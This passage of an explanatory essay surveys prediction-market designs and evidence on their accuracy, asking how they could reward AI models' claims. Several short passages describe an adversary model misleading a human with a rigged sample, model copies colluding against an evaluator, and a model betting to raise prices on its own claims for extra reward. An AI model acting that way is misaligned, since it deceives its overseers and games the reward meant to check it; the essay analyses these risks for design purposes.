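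The method still assumes that respondents start from the same probabilities and expect each other to be honest. It rewards sincere opinion, so someone who believes a popular myth does best by repeating it. It could even favour some errors. If a false rumour has spread further than people realise, the false answer will be surprisingly common, and the method will score it the same way as a truth that many people noticed separately.

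### Markets that resolve themselves

Peer prediction collects separate opinions and leaves the operator to combine them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that combines them in a single price without ever needing a ruling. It works as follows:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports and posts a probability once.
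2. After every report, the operator closes the market with a small probability α.
3. The operator uses the last report in place of the outcome and scores the earlier traders against it.
4. The last k traders before the close receive a flat fee instead of a score.

If the last report is r, a trader who moved the probability from p to q receives

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the LMSR payment averaged over the two outcomes, with r as the probability that the claim is true. In the earlier LMSR example, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.80 won 47.0 if the claim was true and lost 91.6 if it was false. If a self-resolving market closes at 0.94, the same trade earns 0.94 × 47.0 − 0.06 × 91.6 = 38.7, as if each Yes share paid 94 cents.

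A trader can gain by misleading the person whose report determines the payment. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which a claim starts at 50%. The first trader could have seen strong evidence that justifies 99%, but actually saw a weak hint that justifies 49%. The next trader has almost no information, so they multiply the odds they see by only 0.99 or 1.01. If the next trader's report settles the payments, an honest report of 49% scores about −0.69 and a false report of 99% scores about −0.06. The next trader believes the false report and also reports about 99%, and two confident forecasts that nearly match score higher under this rule than two uncertain ones that match exactly.

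The remedy is to score traders only against somebody who has learned much more since. The trader who makes the last report, called the reference trader, has seen the whole history of reports and at least k clues that the trader being scored could not see. If k is large enough, those clues outweigh anything a single false report could do. The main theorem states that honest reporting is then a strict equilibrium: a trader who believes that everyone before and after is honest loses by misreporting. The number of clues must satisfy

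k > ln[ L(e^L − e^(−L)) / (8(gη(1 − η))²) ] / (−ln(1 − δ)), with L = ln((1 − η)/η).

Here η is the smallest probability that any clue has under either answer, and g is the smallest gap, in log odds, between the weights of two different clues. The quantity 1 − δ measures the overlap between the clues people see when the claim is true and those they see when it is false, and it equals 1 if the clues are uninformative.

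When every trader has a clue that is right 80% of the time, η is 0.2, the overlap is 0.8 and g is 2 ln 4. The formula gives 5.35, so six later traders are enough. To score 20 traders on average, the operator would close the market after each report with probability 1/26. In the example with the false 99%, later traders know so little that the formula requires about 1.6 million of them. The formula is conservative, and a direct calculation suggests that about 60,000 would be enough. No market on an obscure claim will attract that many.

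The theorem makes the standard prediction-market assumptions that traders are rational, care only about expected winnings and start from the same probabilities, and that their clues are independent given the true answer. It also assumes that every clue carries a minimum amount of information and that there is a limit on how strong any clue can be. Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the later traders all rely on the same mistaken article, the reference trader will confirm the article's mistake.

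The uninformative equilibrium still exists here, but it is no longer attractive. If everyone repeats the same probability, nobody improves on the previous report, so every score after the first trader's is zero. Honest trading earns more than zero on average, though perhaps not enough to cover hours of research, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of effort to later work. Traders could also all swap Yes and No, but the researchers think it very unlikely that they would coordinate on this.

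Small changes to the design can cause worse problems. An operator who wants to pay people sooner might score each trader against the report made a fixed number of steps later. If that number is even, successive traders can alternate between reporting 0% and 100%. Each report then completely contradicts the previous one and exactly matches the one it is scored against, so the formula gives each trader an infinite reward.

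A self-resolving market rewards traders for agreeing with someone better informed. This is closer to rewarding truth than rewarding agreement with a peer, provided that the later traders have examined evidence about the claim and not only the market price. An operator who has k trusted forecasters can have them trade last, and an auditor could have an expert settle a random sample of claims.

### Letting the evidence settle the claim

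A last report is still only somebody's opinion. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays traders for evidence as well as forecasts, and can use the evidence in place of a ruling. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a blog post from Gensyn, where some of the researchers work, describes a market on which of two AI models is better at reviewing indemnification clauses in contracts. A litigator who has never placed a bet submits a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right. The market pays her for the clause without requiring her to bet on either model.

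The payment comes from a change to the LMSR. In an ordinary LMSR market, b stays constant. Here b falls as good evidence accumulates, and a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to q while lowering b from b₀ to b₁ receives

b₁ ln q − b₀ ln p.

Suppose a piece of evidence lowers b from 100 to 90 while the price stands at 50%. Someone who submits it and leaves the price alone earns 10 ln 2 = 6.93, whichever way the market resolves. At a price of 95%, the same evidence earns only about 2 on average, because less uncertainty remains. The operator can still lose at most 69.3, as in an ordinary LMSR market.

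If no outside event will settle the claim, the market closes once it has accepted K pieces of evidence. Let s be the share that supports Yes, with the rest supporting No. The market then draws the winning side at random, and Yes wins with probability

e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + e^((1 − s)/τ)),

where the constant τ, called the temperature, sets how random the draw is. The reason for drawing at random is that traders can hide evidence. Someone who owns Yes shares and knows of five facts that favour No would like to keep them quiet, and under a simple majority rule those five facts could decide everything. With the random draw, a trader who holds 5 of the 100 pieces can shift the chance of Yes by at most 25 percentage points at τ = 0.1, and by at most 2.5 points at τ = 1.

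A strategy is dominant if it pays best whatever the others do, so a trader can follow it without expecting the others to be honest, which peer prediction requires. Honesty is exactly dominant when an outside event settles the claim. In an evidence market that settles itself, honesty is "nearly dominant", meaning that submitting all your evidence and stating your true belief pays within a small amount ε of the best possible. The operator can make ε as small as they like by raising the temperature τ, but the draw then depends less on the evidence. If 70 of 100 pieces support Yes, Yes wins 98% of the time at τ = 0.1 and only 60% of the time at τ = 1.

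Traders are forecasting this draw, so the price no longer estimates how likely the claim is to be true. At τ = 1, even unanimous evidence gives Yes only a 73% chance. With b starting at 100, the formula in the proof requires a temperature τ of about 21 to guarantee that someone with 5% of the evidence can't gain more than 1 by hiding some of it. Unanimous evidence would then give Yes a 51% chance. The formula is a worst-case bound, but at that temperature a reward based on the price would barely distinguish strong claims from weak ones. Gensyn replies that the draw exists only to pay people, and that anyone who wants the answer should read it from the evidence. A developer who follows this advice would compute the model's reward from the evidence and ignore the price.

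Hossain and colleagues use a language model to keep out fabricated, irrelevant and duplicate evidence. They reject peer prediction for this job because the people qualified to check a submission may own shares in the result. The model accepts or rejects each piece of evidence and states its reasons. Anyone who disagrees can put up money to bid for the right to challenge the decision, and the model then decides again after reading the challenger's argument. Challengers get their money back with a small reward if they succeed and lose it if they fail. The researchers admit that the judge model remains a single point of failure, and that they have not modelled the cost of finding evidence.

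That drawback could matter a great deal, because each accepted piece of evidence counts once towards the result, so thirty weak studies would outweigh three strong ones. Counting makes sense when each piece is a test question that an AI model answers rightly or wrongly. Gensyn concedes that for a question such as whether a policy worked, someone still has to turn the studies into a verdict. Evidence markets reward what the admitted evidence supports, which may be closer to the truth than any tally of opinions. But they depend on a judge model that might have the same blind spots as the model being trained.

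### Predicting where a reader's opinion will end up

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed replacing the crowd of traders with two AI models and one human. One model, the predictor, forecasts the human's final opinion of a claim. The other, the adversary, then writes something meant to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor revises its forecast, the adversary writes again, and after several rounds the human gives a final opinion. Training rewards the predictor for matching that opinion and the adversary for moving the forecast.

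Suppose the claim is that a supplement prevents colds. The predictor forecasts that the human will end up 70% confident, because the manufacturer's trial sounds convincing. The adversary points out that the participants knew who was getting the supplement, and the human's confidence drops to 20%. On the next similar claim, the predictor starts at 20%, and the adversary can no longer earn anything with that objection. If training succeeds, the predictor's first answer is what the human would believe after hearing every argument that could have changed their mind. The developer can then use that answer without anyone having to hear the arguments.

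*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. It says the design is meant to keep each trader focused on the current trade, so that the trader has less reason to plan ahead.

The procedure ends with an opinion that no further message would change, but that opinion may still be wrong. Suppose the human must estimate the sum of 100 numbers but can check only a few. The adversary says that it picked two at random, 20 and 30, so the sum should be about 2,500. In fact it chose two of the largest, and the true sum is about 1,000. A later message could expose the trick, so the adversary earns nothing from it in the long run if the human has time to read the correction and can recognise that it is right. On a hard enough question, the human can do neither. The forecast may also never settle, because there may always be another message that would change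 the human's mind.

Hubinger's scheme therefore rewards agreement with a person's considered opinion. It improves on ratings from hurried annotators to the extent that the person has heard the best objections. It doesn't reward the predictor or the adversary for reaching a truth that the person could never be persuaded to accept.

### When a correction costs money

The adversary earns its reward by changing a belief. An annotator who rates an answer right after reading it also rewards how it changed their beliefs. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives a small example of how this goes wrong even when the reader is perfectly rational and nobody says anything false.

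A reader starts with a 10% belief that some event will happen. A seller of information knows a striking fact, which on its own would justify raising that belief to 40%. The seller also knows a second fact that puts the first in context, and both together justify 20%. The reader pays according to how much the information seems to have improved their expected logarithmic score:

| What the reader hears | Belief afterwards | Improvement, as the reader sees it then | Improvement, judged with both facts |
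|---|---|---|---|
| The striking fact only | 40% | 0.31 | −0.05 |
| Both facts | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The seller earns about seven times as much by reporting only the striking fact as by reporting both facts, so they leave out the correction. The reader is then worse off than if they had heard nothing, because their estimate moves from 10% to 40%, and 10% is closer to the right answer.

Part of the evidence-market design has a similar weakness. For claims that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues measure the quality of evidence by how far it moves the judge model's estimate. The striking fact scores 0.31 alone, but the two facts submitted together score 0.04. A trader who submitted them one after the other would collect 0.31 for the first and 0.09 for the second, which corrects it. The judge might therefore still see the correction, but the trader would earn most of the money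 for misleading the judge.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh address this by letting the reader consult the market again before deciding what the information is worth. They build on the Information Bazaar, an earlier design in which a language model inspects information on a buyer's behalf and decides whether to buy it. In their version, the model can also buy information about that purchase, then information about the second purchase, and so on to a fixed depth. It can use everything it has bought when it makes the final decision.

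Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example of why keeping the advice matters. A person can eat raw legumes, boiled legumes or rice. The market offers two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. As advice on which of these to buy, it then offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer's model uses the advice only to choose between the first two facts, the buyer learns that legumes are toxic and eats rice. If the advice also informs the choice of food, the buyer eats boiled legumes, the best choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what the market will offer should expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that uses only information the buyer has paid for.

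For training, they propose a scheme closer to Hubinger's, extended from yes-or-no forecasts to any decision. A developer runs many copies of the same AI model, which take turns adding information until adding more has no expected gain for any copy. After that, a human evaluator uses all the information provided to work out what each contribution was worth.

In the example above, suppose one copy states only the striking fact and the next copy supplies the correction. The evaluator ends at 20% and uses that final belief to score each copy. The first copy loses 0.05 for moving the belief from 10% to 40%, and the second gains 0.09 for moving it from 40% to 20%. If the first copy gives both facts, it earns 0.04 and leaves the others nothing to add, so giving both is its best choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove in general that, in equilibrium, the first copy makes the statement the evaluator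 values most among those that no later copy can profitably extend.

The reward is still a human judgement, made by an evaluator who can take in the whole exchange and update on it correctly. It comes closer to truth than immediate approval because each copy has to account for what the others could reveal. The number of copies must be open-ended because the rewards don't add up to a fixed total, so a fixed number of copies could cooperate to raise their combined reward to the evaluator's detriment. The possibility that another copy will join and expose them is supposed to prevent this.

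The researchers also describe a case in which their mechanism fails. Suppose an easily made argument shows that an evaluator's current choice is wrong, and the better choice is worth 1 more. A second easily made argument seems to refute the first, and refuting the second would cost 100. Any copy that offers the correct argument can expect another to attack it, and defending it would cost far more than it could earn. So no copy offers it, and the evaluator keeps the wrong choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to show that the outcome is never worse than the best one by more than the cost of defending the correct information, but they have not proved it.

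## Controlled experiments with human traders

Theoretical predictions of when a market price should be accurate depend on assumptions about how hard traders work, how much they know and how they react to each other's bets. Researchers have tested these assumptions by giving two groups of forecasters the same questions at the same time, and by running markets whose rules they controlled.

### Real money against play money

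A developer who needed prices for thousands of claims would find points much easier to use than cash, because many countries restrict gambling and a company can't reasonably ask its staff to bet their own savings. The first direct comparison of points and cash began as a wager. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who ran the play-money site NewsFutures, recalled in Jewish World Review that he challenged the economist Justin Wolfers, who believed that good forecasts required real money, and that they bet a French wine against a Californian one.

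In *Prediction Markets*, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) followed 208 American football games over 14 weeks of the 2003 season. For each game, they recorded the last price before noon on game day from both NewsFutures and TradeSports, a real-money betting exchange. The Brier score was about 0.22 on both sites, compared with 0.25 for calling every game a toss-up. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th.

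The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives people a better reason to do research, but the biggest bets in a real-money market may come from someone who inherited a fortune. On a play-money site, the only way to get rich is to forecast well, so the biggest bets come from people with good records. Some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

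Football is a weak test of whether real money motivates traders to gather information, because newspapers and bookmakers had already done the research and play-money traders could read it for free. Traders also chose which site to join, so the results may reflect differences between the two groups as well as between real and play money. A later comparison found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events outside sport, as one would expect if traders had to find information about those events themselves.

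Play money can be worth something to the people who use it. NewsFutures let its richest players bid for prizes, and Manifold used to let traders turn their points into donations to charity. In April 2024 Manifold announced that it would cut the value of those donations by a factor of ten after a short grace period. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that the number of donations to the most popular fund rose more than a hundredfold in the following week. These traders evidently cared what their points could buy, so Manifold's record from that time doesn't show how people would trade for points alone.

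### Markets against scored polls

Scored polls, like markets, reward good forecasts. Forecasters state probabilities and the organisers rank them by Brier score, so nobody needs a person to bet against. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compares markets with scored polls on 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a forecasting tournament. Researchers from the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls, so people could not choose the system that suited them, as they may have done in the football study.

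Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Almanac's *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the comparison excluded the project's "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, so the polls' advantage did not come from them.

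Each adjustment does a job that a market is supposed to do by itself. The latest trades set the price, so old opinions drop out. Successful traders have more to bet with. Recalibration is the least obvious of the three. When people hold independent clues, as in the earlier example where an average of 80% should have been 94%, the average opinion is too timid, and the organisers can correct it by pushing it away from 50%. One simple formula replaces the average p with

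pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, an average of 80% becomes 94%, which is right if the two people had independent clues. If both had read the same article, the right value would be a = 1, which leaves the average at 80%. The forecasts alone don't show how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, so the organisers have to estimate a from questions that have already resolved. They need the same record to decide whose forecasts deserve extra weight. A poll is therefore a poor substitute for a market when a project starts, but improves after a few hundred rulings.

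The polls had their biggest advantage at the beginning of long-running questions. Traders who take a position then have to leave their money in it longest, which may be part of the reason, but early market prices are also based on few trades.

Market prices and polls can be used together. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities gave significantly more accurate forecasts than prices alone. People evidently knew things that the prices did not reflect, and anyone already paying for a market can also ask its traders for probabilities at little extra cost.

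### Betting on whether published findings replicate

Claims in scientific papers are more like most of what a language model asserts than questions about football or geopolitics are, because a trader has to read evidence and decide whether it supports the conclusion. Researchers can test such a claim by replicating the study, or repeating it with new data. The replication usually counts as a success if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

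Since 2012, several groups have run markets on whether findings would replicate, before the replication results came out. They recruit academics through mailing lists and social media, and first ask each one how likely every finding is to replicate. The academics then receive tokens worth real money and trade for about two weeks, with access to the original papers and the replication plans.

Dreber and colleagues (2015) and Forsell and colleagues (2019) ran such markets on psychology experiments. Camerer and colleagues ran them on experimental economics (2016) and on social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science* (2018). All four projects used the LMSR. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled their results, which cover 103 findings and 7,850 trades. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*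 (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added markets on classic findings about social psychology and decision-making. In the table, a final price or average survey answer of at least 50% counts as a forecast that the finding will replicate.

| Markets | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Prices right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
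| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Forsell and colleagues, psychology | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Camerer and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| These four, pooled by Gordon and colleagues | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% |

The pooled hit rate of 73% is well above chance, but in some of the studies the market did little or no better than a simple guess that every finding would replicate. In economics, that guess would have matched the market. In the 2026 study, it would have been right 16 times out of 28, compared with 18 for the market.

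Low prices were a more reliable sign of failure than high prices were of success. In the pooled data, prices pointed to failure for 31 findings, of which only three replicated, and to success for the other 72, of which 25 failed. A developer who used such prices to penalise doubtful claims would therefore seldom penalise a sound one, but a developer who used them to reward well-supported claims would reward one that fails to replicate about a third of the time.

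Prices were too optimistic, averaging 63% when only 49% of the findings replicated. A steady bias of 14 points adds at least 0.14², or about 0.02, to the Brier score, but anyone with past results can correct for it. Part of the bias may come from the replication results rather than the prices. Dreber's project and Camerer's first used samples large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size originally reported. Original studies tend to exaggerate their effects, so some of those replications were probably too small to detect a real but weaker effect. Traders who bet on such a finding would have lost their tokens even though the effect was real.

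Gordon and colleagues estimate that 65% of the markets' eventual improvement in accuracy came within the first hour of trading, and 90% within a week. Later trades mostly moved prices without making them more accurate.

### What betting adds to asking

Prices and survey averages agreed closely in all these projects, so it is unclear whether the betting was worth the extra effort. Markets predicted 73% of outcomes correctly and surveys 66%, a gap small enough to be luck. Gordon and colleagues found a clearer advantage for markets in the average distance between forecast and outcome, which was 0.384 for prices and 0.423 for surveys.

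That measure is not a proper score, because it rewards exaggeration. Forecasts that are usually on the right side of 50% improve on it just by becoming more extreme, and market prices were more extreme than survey averages. Gordon and colleagues also tried replacing the average survey answer with the share of people who answered above 50%. This discards information but makes the forecasts more extreme, and the distance fell to 0.39, almost as low as the markets'.

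Under the Brier score, which doesn't reward exaggeration, the advantage of prices over surveys nearly disappears. Chandrashekar and colleagues report 0.22 for prices and 0.24 for surveys. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.188 and 0.202 on 26 studies. Neither difference is statistically significant, though with so few studies only a large difference would be. Chandrashekar and colleagues add that the surveys always came before the trading, and people who expect to bet on their answers soon may think harder about them, so a survey with no market after it might do worse.

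Traders may also have relied heavily on the p-values already reported in the papers. A p-value measures how surprising a study's data would be if there were no effect, and smaller values are stronger evidence. In the pooled data, findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the rest replicated 28% of the time. Those rates imply that predictions based only on this threshold would have been right for about 75 of the 103 findings, and the markets were also right for 75. The prices did contain some additional information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, against 0.46 for the threshold, but this was a modest gain from two weeks of trading by dozens of academics.

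Research during the COVID-19 pandemic found similar results. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts on 100 claims, 29 of which were later tested in replications with large enough samples. Final market prices were right on 69% of the 29, surveys on 72%, and a rule based on p-values on 76%. Each method was only one claim ahead of the next, which is too small a difference to rank them. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time, since 19 of the 29 did.

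Traders did worse when they had no earlier result to look up. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* describes markets on 22 hypotheses from a social science programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The studies tested whether established theories held in new settings rather than replicating earlier work, so there was no original p-value. Marcoci and colleagues note that the 39 participants were right half the time, whether they traded or answered a survey. Twenty-two hypotheses are too few to rule out modest skill, and the participants also had to predict the results of an unfamiliar kind of statistical test. But language models often make new claims that have no published test behind them, and this experiment comes closest to that situation.

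### Markets in which most claims never get a ruling

Replications are slow and expensive, so it would help if a market could price many claims and settle only a few. But traders earn nothing from a claim that nobody checks, so they will ignore any claim they expect to go unchecked.

Holzmeister and colleagues tested a way around this, called a decision market. In their version, 162 social scientists traded on 41 online experiments, knowing that the prices would decide which ones the researchers replicated. The researchers promised to replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. They also scaled up the payouts to make up for the chance of not being picked. A study in the middle group had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so bets on it paid 8.5 times as much if it was drawn. On average, a well-judged bet therefore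 earned the same wherever the price ended up, at least for a trader who didn't mind the extra risk. (An auditor could use the same device to settle only a sample of a model's claims.)

Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated (83%), as did four of the 12 lowest-priced ones (33%). The average prices in the two groups were close to these rates, at 87% and 30%. The researchers had picked studies with extreme prices, where prices should predict best, and had expected a somewhat stronger relationship between price and replication than they found.

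Nine verdicts changed when the same 26 replications were judged by whether the new result was statistically compatible with the original estimate. An imprecise original study passes this test easily because almost any new result is compatible with it, while a precise study can fail even if the effect is real. Six of the 12 highest-priced studies now counted as failures, compared with three of the 12 lowest-priced. The traders had been betting on statistical significance, so the changed verdicts don't mean they were wrong. But statisticians disagree about which test is better, and a developer who read these prices as the probability that a finding is "true" would have got a different signal depending on which test was used.

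DARPA funded a much larger attempt, a programme called SCORE. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers. One team used paid surveys and prediction markets, and another held structured small-group discussions of each claim. The programme's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 151 of the claims replicated. The study therefore covered at most about one in 18 of the papers with forecasts.

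At that rate, an operator who wanted bets to be worth as much as in a fully settled market would have to pay about 18 times the usual amount on the claims that were checked. The expected cost stays the same, but a trader's income depends much more on which claims happen to be checked. PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) calls the human experts "reasonably accurate" at forecasting replication, which fits the hit rates of the smaller projects. It is somewhat reassuring that the approach did not obviously fail when most forecasts had no prospect of being checked.

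### Moving prices on purpose

The experiments described so far took traders' motives for granted, but others have tested what happens when someone bets for reasons unrelated to the claim. The cleanest method is to place bets at random and compare the affected prices with prices that were left alone.

Colin Camerer tried to manipulate the odds at racetracks in an experiment published in 1998. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he bet on randomly chosen horses and cancelled the bets about 12 minutes later, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reviewed the early evidence in *Prediction Markets* (2004) and concluded that manipulation had not had "much of a discernible effect on prices, except during a short transition phase".

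Early laboratory work suggested that market prices can withstand manipulation. Hanson, Oprea and David Porter (2006) gave some traders a reason to push the price up, and found that the others allowed for this, so prices stayed as accurate as before. Rasooly and Rozzi object that laboratory markets usually consist of students betting on questions such as how many balls are in an urn, and that a laboratory can run only a handful of markets. These limits make it hard to tell an effect from noise, or to learn which kinds of market are vulnerable.

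Their own experiment used 817 markets on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned each market, with equal probability, to one of three treatments: buying Yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buying No shares until it fell by 5 points, or doing nothing. They recorded prices hourly for 30 days and again after 60 days. The bets created a 10-point gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days, by which time other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation.

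Several features of Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment explain why its effects lasted and Camerer's did not. Camerer withdrew his bets, while they left theirs in place for other traders to correct. Racegoers often see similar races and probably share an idea of what the odds should be. Many Manifold markets are about one-off events for which the price is the only estimate available, so a trader who sees it rise may assume that someone has learned something. A 5-point move is also small enough to look plausible. And with 817 markets, ordinary price movements average out. Rhode and Strumpf found no lasting effect in an earlier experiment on the 2000 US presidential election, but they had placed only 15 bets in two related markets.

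Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations show that a manipulation can persist even if it fools no traders. In the simplest version, 11 traders with equal wealth hold beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and none of them learns from the price. After an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%, it moves only about 40% of the way back, because cautious traders limit how much they risk to correct it. The price recovers less if traders learn from it, and not at all if they adopt it as their own belief. It recovers further when there are more traders or when their initial beliefs are closer together.

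The real markets followed this pattern. The table gives the share of the initial gap that had closed after one week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with it (or above the median) | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Trading volume in the past 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% |

Of these differences, only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also couldn't assign the features at random, so a busy market may have recovered faster for some other reason. Still, the Metaculus figure suggests that in a market on model claims, giving traders an independent estimate may protect a price better than adding more traders who know only the price.

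The Manifold experiment is not a fair test of Hanson and Oprea's argument that a manipulator can make prices more accurate. Their argument assumes that traders suspect manipulation and can profit from correcting it. The Manifold traders had no reason to suspect manipulation and very little to gain from correcting it. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 points, or $2, to move. If a price starts at a correct 50% and a $2 trade moves it by 5 percentage points, a trader who reverses the move can expect to make about 10 cents.

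Larger stakes did not obviously change the result. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency traders could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered only in part; among markets with some trading in the previous day, 43% of the gap had closed by the end of the follow-up, compared with 51% in the play-money experiment. But the reward for correcting a price was still only about 60 cents in a typical market, so the experiment is weak evidence about markets with thousands of dollars at stake.

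Pushes of this size make a forecast only slightly less accurate. If a price was right to begin with, an error of e adds e² to its expected Brier score, so a 5-point push adds 0.0025, and the 3 points or so that remain after 60 days add less than 0.001. A reward based on price is more vulnerable, because training responds to small, consistent advantages. A model that could raise the price of each of its claims by 5 points for $2 would collect the extra reward every time. It could probably raise prices more than that, since Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet per market and expect repeated bets of varying size to move prices further.

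This manipulation does not affect outcome rewards. Among the 46 Manifold markets that had resolved within 60 days, the experimenters' bets had no detectable effect on the final price, because the ruling had replaced the traders' price.

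## The accuracy record of markets in operation

Experiments let researchers choose the questions and control the rules, but few cover more than a few hundred claims. Betting and forecasting platforms have settled about a million claims, and researchers can compare past prices with the rulings that followed.

### A million resolved questions

The broadest study, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) in *PNAS*, used about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The questions covered twelve subject areas, and the forecasts were made from hours to years ahead. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. This held across the platforms and in many of the subject areas, although a finer breakdown showed consistent over- or underestimation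 in some "highly consequential areas". The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, also reports that forecasts were calibrated even early on, when little information was available.

*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) gives accuracy figures for individual platforms. Hypermind sells forecasts and runs a play-money market, but an independent project, Brier.fyi, collected the data on Kalshi and Polymarket. The paper takes the price halfway through each market's life, groups the prices into bands five percentage points wide, and compares each band with the outcomes. The average gap was 1.6 percentage points on Kalshi and 2.0 on Polymarket.

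Kalshi's small gap is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because 88% of its 347,373 markets were priced between 45% and 50%. The site runs huge numbers of short, recurring contracts that are designed to be close to coin tosses. Prices in that range averaged 47.5%, and 45.8% of the claims came true, so the prices were well calibrated. But their Brier score was about 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

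Decker criticises the *PNAS* study for focusing on calibration and compares Brier scores instead. By that measure, the markets consistently beat the other forecasts he tried, except for the odds on sports betting sites, which are themselves market prices.

### What a 70-cent price means

A good average can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked for such errors in 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the trades by subject, time to resolution and size, and fitted to each group the formula that poll organisers use for recalibration, pᵇ / (pᵇ + (1 − p)ᵇ). An exponent b above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%, and one below 1 means that they were too extreme. (Le's full version also allows for a general tilt towards Yes or No.) Applied to a Kalshi price of 70 cents, Le's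 exponents give these probabilities:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 68% | 71% | 69% |

Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, and Le found the same on Polymarket. Short-term weather prices were too far from 50%. A check that doesn't rely on the formula gives similar results. At a price of 75 cents, about 89% of political claims came true, compared with 69% of weather claims.

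In political markets on Kalshi, large trades also took place at worse prices, with b at 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. One might have expected the opposite, since people who know something have a reason to bet more. On Polymarket the difference was smaller and could be due to chance.

Politics was the worst-calibrated subject on Kalshi, with a calibration error of 0.024, while every other subject was close to zero. Yet it also had the best Brier score, 0.119, because its discrimination was 0.147. Sport had almost no calibration error, but its discrimination was only 0.063 and its Brier score was 0.185. Removing all calibration error would improve the political score to 0.095 and leave the sports score almost unchanged. Some of the difference between the subjects reflects the questions rather than the traders, since an election in a safe state is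 easier to predict than a football game.

Le's exponents are too rough for a precise correction. Thousands of trades may concern the same election, so they are not independent evidence. When Le accounted for this, about half of the variation between groups turned out to be noise. The exponent for political markets also averages over markets that have little in common. Depending on the horizon, b ranged from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts about the Trump administration.

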